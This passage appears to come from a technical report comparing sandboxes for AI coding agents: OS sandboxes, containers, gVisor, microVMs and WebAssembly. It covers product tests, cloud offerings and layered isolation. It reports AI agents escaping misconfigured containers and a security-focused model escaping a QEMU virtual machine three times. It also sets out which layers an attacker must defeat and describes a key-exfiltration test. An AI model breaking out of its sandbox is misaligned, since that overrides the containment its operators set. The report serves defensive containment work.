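| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A sixth product, VibeBox, met the criteria, but Prasakis couldn't get it to work on either of two Macs.

A product passed a test if it had a built-in, documented way to do the task, however awkward. To limit bias, Prasakis fixed the criteria in advance and separately recorded how much effort each task took. But the developer of one product still chose and ran all the tests. SideKernel's lead in file sharing comes partly from two clipboard tests that no other product passed.

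The totals also give every test equal weight, so pasting an image counts as much as restricting connections to chosen websites, which SideKernel could not do. A team that needs to control network traffic should therefore prefer Docker Sandboxes to SideKernel, despite the equal scores. None of the tests measured resistance to attack, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

The tests also left out operating-system sandboxes. Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, compared two of these with two microVM products for Kudelski Security in November. The operating-system sandboxes were nono and Nvidia's OpenShell, which both use Landlock on Linux, and the microVM products were Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox.

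TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, published in September, tested four sandboxes against six kinds of attack, using a fake application with a `.env` file full of API keys. The sandboxes were Claude Code's own, nono, and two that TNG had developed, one of them based on a Docker container. None blocked every attack, but TNG judged each of them better than no sandbox. TNG had an interest in the result, though it reported that its own sandboxes also failed to block some attacks.

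### A weaker sandbox left on, or a stronger one avoided?

Some developers would leave an operating-system sandbox on but avoid a microVM. Which of the two protects them more depends on two numbers:

protection = share of sessions with the sandbox on × share of harm it stops in them

Suppose, with invented figures, that an operating-system sandbox is on in 90% of sessions and stops 60% of the harm in those sessions, while a microVM is on in 40% and stops 90%. The sandbox then prevents 54% of all harm and the microVM 36%. The microVM would have to be on in 60% of sessions to match the sandbox. Real figures can't be derived from the survey or the product tests.

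Operating-system sandboxes are appealing because they require little work from the developer. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) calls sandboxing "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement". A built-in sandbox can be on by default, as it is in Codex, so it can protect the 21 people who had never considered one. It also avoids the setup and file sharing that current and former users complained about.

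Supporters of microVMs can answer that people don't avoid them as much as this argument assumes. Among the survey's 26 current sandbox users, 12 used Docker Sandboxes, 9 used a full virtual machine and 7 used nono, with some using more than one. Operating-system sandboxes can also become annoying. A developer who keeps compiler caches outside the usual folders, for instance, has to keep adding exceptions, and each exception weakens the policy. The agent can install and change anything inside a microVM without further exceptions.

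An operating-system sandbox is generally the better choice for work that the developer supervises, provided its policy blocks access to keys and limits the network. Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default, so the user has to enable it. A microVM tends to be better for unattended work, because nobody is there to notice a strange command and the agent has hours to find a way around the policy.

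*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes of a newer design that sends every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi to a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can reach only the folders and hosts the developer allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly, another Apple's containers and the third QEMU. All three follow the same protocols, so a developer could change the boundary without setting up the agent again.

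### A service for many customers

On a shared service, the main danger is a customer who rents a sandbox to attack other customers. With containers, one exploitable kernel flaw would expose every customer on the machine, so services such as E2B and Vercel use microVMs.

AWS now sells Firecracker microVMs directly as Lambda MicroVMs. Each user or session gets its own microVM, which keeps its memory and disk throughout the session and pauses when the user is away. Each microVM can run for up to eight hours. For Claude agents, AWS's documentation describes a setup where Anthropic runs the model and the agent's main loop, while tool calls run in a microVM that the customer controls.

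AWS Nitro Sandboxes are meant for customers who already run containers on AWS. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) dates their launch to 9 November. Each Kubernetes pod or similar workload gets a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that the customer's rented machine launches these virtual machines and supplies their memory and processors. They run beside the rented machine instead of inside it, and AWS's Nitro hypervisor keeps them apart.

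This arrangement avoids nested virtualization, which three of the six microVM escapes of 2026 required. The rented machine still supplies the sandboxes' input and output, so its kernel may handle some work for them.

Nitro Sandboxes have two modes. The isolated mode protects the host and neighbouring workloads. The confidential mode also protects the workload from the host's administrators, and can withhold secrets until the sandbox proves which code it is running. AWS charges nothing extra for either mode.

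InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that the sandboxes can't use GPU passthrough and that each virtual processor supports at most five of them, so 10,000 sandboxes would need at least 2,000 virtual processors. It also reports that customers get half the computing power on machines whose cores run two threads at once. This is probably because AWS doesn't let two sandboxes share a core, a restriction that would also protect against side channels.

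gVisor is the best alternative for a service that needs GPUs or more sandboxes per machine. Pillar Security, which analysed 14 sandboxes for coding agents, reports that Modal runs more than 20,000 containers under gVisor. It also lists Daytona as a service based on ordinary containers that start in about 90 milliseconds, although Prasakis's list credits Daytona with microVMs as well. Fast starts are a poor reason to accept a shared kernel here, since a service can start microVMs from snapshots or keep a pool of them ready.

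### Training and testing

In large-scale training, one company owns all the sandboxes, so theft between customers is less of a concern than an agent ruining a training run by reading another attempt's answers or using up the machine's memory. Companies therefore often choose containers or gVisor, which let them run more sandboxes on each machine. Amazon trains coding agents in containers, Tencent uses gVisor, and DeepSeek uses both containers and microVMs.

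Some evidence suggests that careful configuration is enough to contain many models. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) reports tests in which agents escaped from misconfigured containers but never from hardened containers or gVisor. A researcher at the security company Escape wrote the article, and the company sponsored it. The result applies to the agents and kernels tested, and a newly discovered kernel flaw could change it.

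The case for a different boundary is much stronger when the model is good at hacking. OpenAI's models got past their isolation in July. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that a model for security work escaped from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine three times. A team testing such models should use separate physical machines with no route to its other systems, and add virtual machines or gVisor as another layer.

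Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, a project of the Kubernetes community, helps to manage sandboxes in large numbers. As Podala Narasimha describes it, the project gives each sandbox a lasting identity and its own stored state. It also supplies templates and pre-warmed pools. An abridged definition looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: session-7f3a
spec:
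  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
```

The `runtimeClassName` line selects gVisor. On a cluster with Kata Containers, the operator can put Kata's name there to get a microVM instead, without changing the agent's image. The last line keeps the cluster's credentials out of the sandbox.

Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes, but the chosen runtime provides the isolation. If the operator omits the `runtimeClassName` line, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default runtime, which usually runs ordinary containers. An administrator can set a policy that rejects sandboxes that omit the line. AWS's guide to running Agent Sandbox uses and recommends gVisor, both for testing agents and for platforms with many customers.

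### Small tools and plug-ins

A small tool usually needs one or two permissions, such as reading a calendar or sending a message. The main danger is that it gets far more. A plug-in that runs as an ordinary process has all the user's permissions, and someone outside the company may have written it.

WebAssembly and V8 isolates fit this work well because a tool can use only the functions the operator passes in, and a new instance starts almost at once. In Prasakis's list of agent sandboxes, Capsule uses WebAssembly, and pctx uses V8 isolates together with containers.

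The best reason to choose something other than WebAssembly is that many useful tools already exist as ordinary programs, which somebody would have to port. An operating-system sandbox can confine such a program as it is. One such sandbox, nono, can give each tool call its own limited permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026). The article points out that an agent with too many permissions still holds all its keys inside a container or microVM. One large microVM around an agent and all its tools therefore wouldn't stop a calendar plug-in from using the key to the company's payment system.

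### When does a second layer help?

In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, Geiger (2026) argues that no single sandbox covers every threat to a coding agent. To test this argument, Geiger ran the same agent in a Kata microVM, in an ordinary container under OpenShell, and in both at once (Red Hat, 2026). OpenShell applies Landlock and seccomp rules and sends network traffic through a proxy with an allowlist.

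| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| send keys to an unapproved server | succeeded | blocked | blocked |
| use Copy Fail to change a file that another container reads | failed | succeeded | failed |

Red Hat ran the first attack as a direct command instead of waiting for a model to follow an injected instruction, which made it a fair test of the proxy. For the second attack, it started another container from the same image and checked whether the file had changed there too. The file had changed when OpenShell was used alone, because both containers used the host's page cache.

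Red Hat sells the microVM layer and chose one attack that suited each product, so the test doesn't measure how often either attack happens. It labelled the second result "host compromised", but the test only changed a harmless file in another container. Red Hat argues that OpenShell couldn't just block the flawed cryptographic interface because encryption libraries need it, but Docker's default filter now blocks it. A microVM behind a network firewall such as Vercel's would have stopped the first attack without a second sandbox.

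The test does show why two layers that share a kernel can fail together. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating one layer and a 5% chance of defeating the other. If the attacker needs a separate flaw for each, the chance of getting through both is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If there is also a 3% chance of a flaw in shared code that opens both layers at once, the total is at least 3%, however strong each layer is otherwise.

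| Combination | What an attacker normally has to defeat |
|---|---|
| Landlock rules inside a container | the host's kernel, once |
| container inside a microVM | the guest's kernel, then the VMM or the host's kernel |
| gVisor inside a virtual machine | the Sentry, then the virtual machine's kernel, then the hypervisor or VMM |
| WebAssembly inside a confined process | the WebAssembly runtime, then the host's kernel |

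Adding Landlock to a container still helps against mistakes, because it can protect a file that the container's settings left exposed. But it doesn't help against an attacker who can exploit a flaw like Copy Fail.

A container inside a microVM adds limited protection. Attackers needed root in the guest to exploit several of the microVM flaws of 2026, so a hardened container would force them to find a flaw in the guest's kernel first. Allowing privileged containers, for example so that the agent can build Docker images, removes this extra step. The operator should then count only the microVM as a boundary.

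One of the two layers can fail without the other, even if the guest and the host both run Linux with the same bug. The exception is when the guest can reach the flawed code in the host's kernel, as it could with PwnEscape.

Running WebAssembly inside a confined process relies on two different mechanisms, the compiler and the kernel, so a single flaw is unlikely to defeat both. But the kernel's confinement protects only what is outside the process. If the operator keeps ten customers' modules and keys in one process, a flaw in the runtime exposes all of them.
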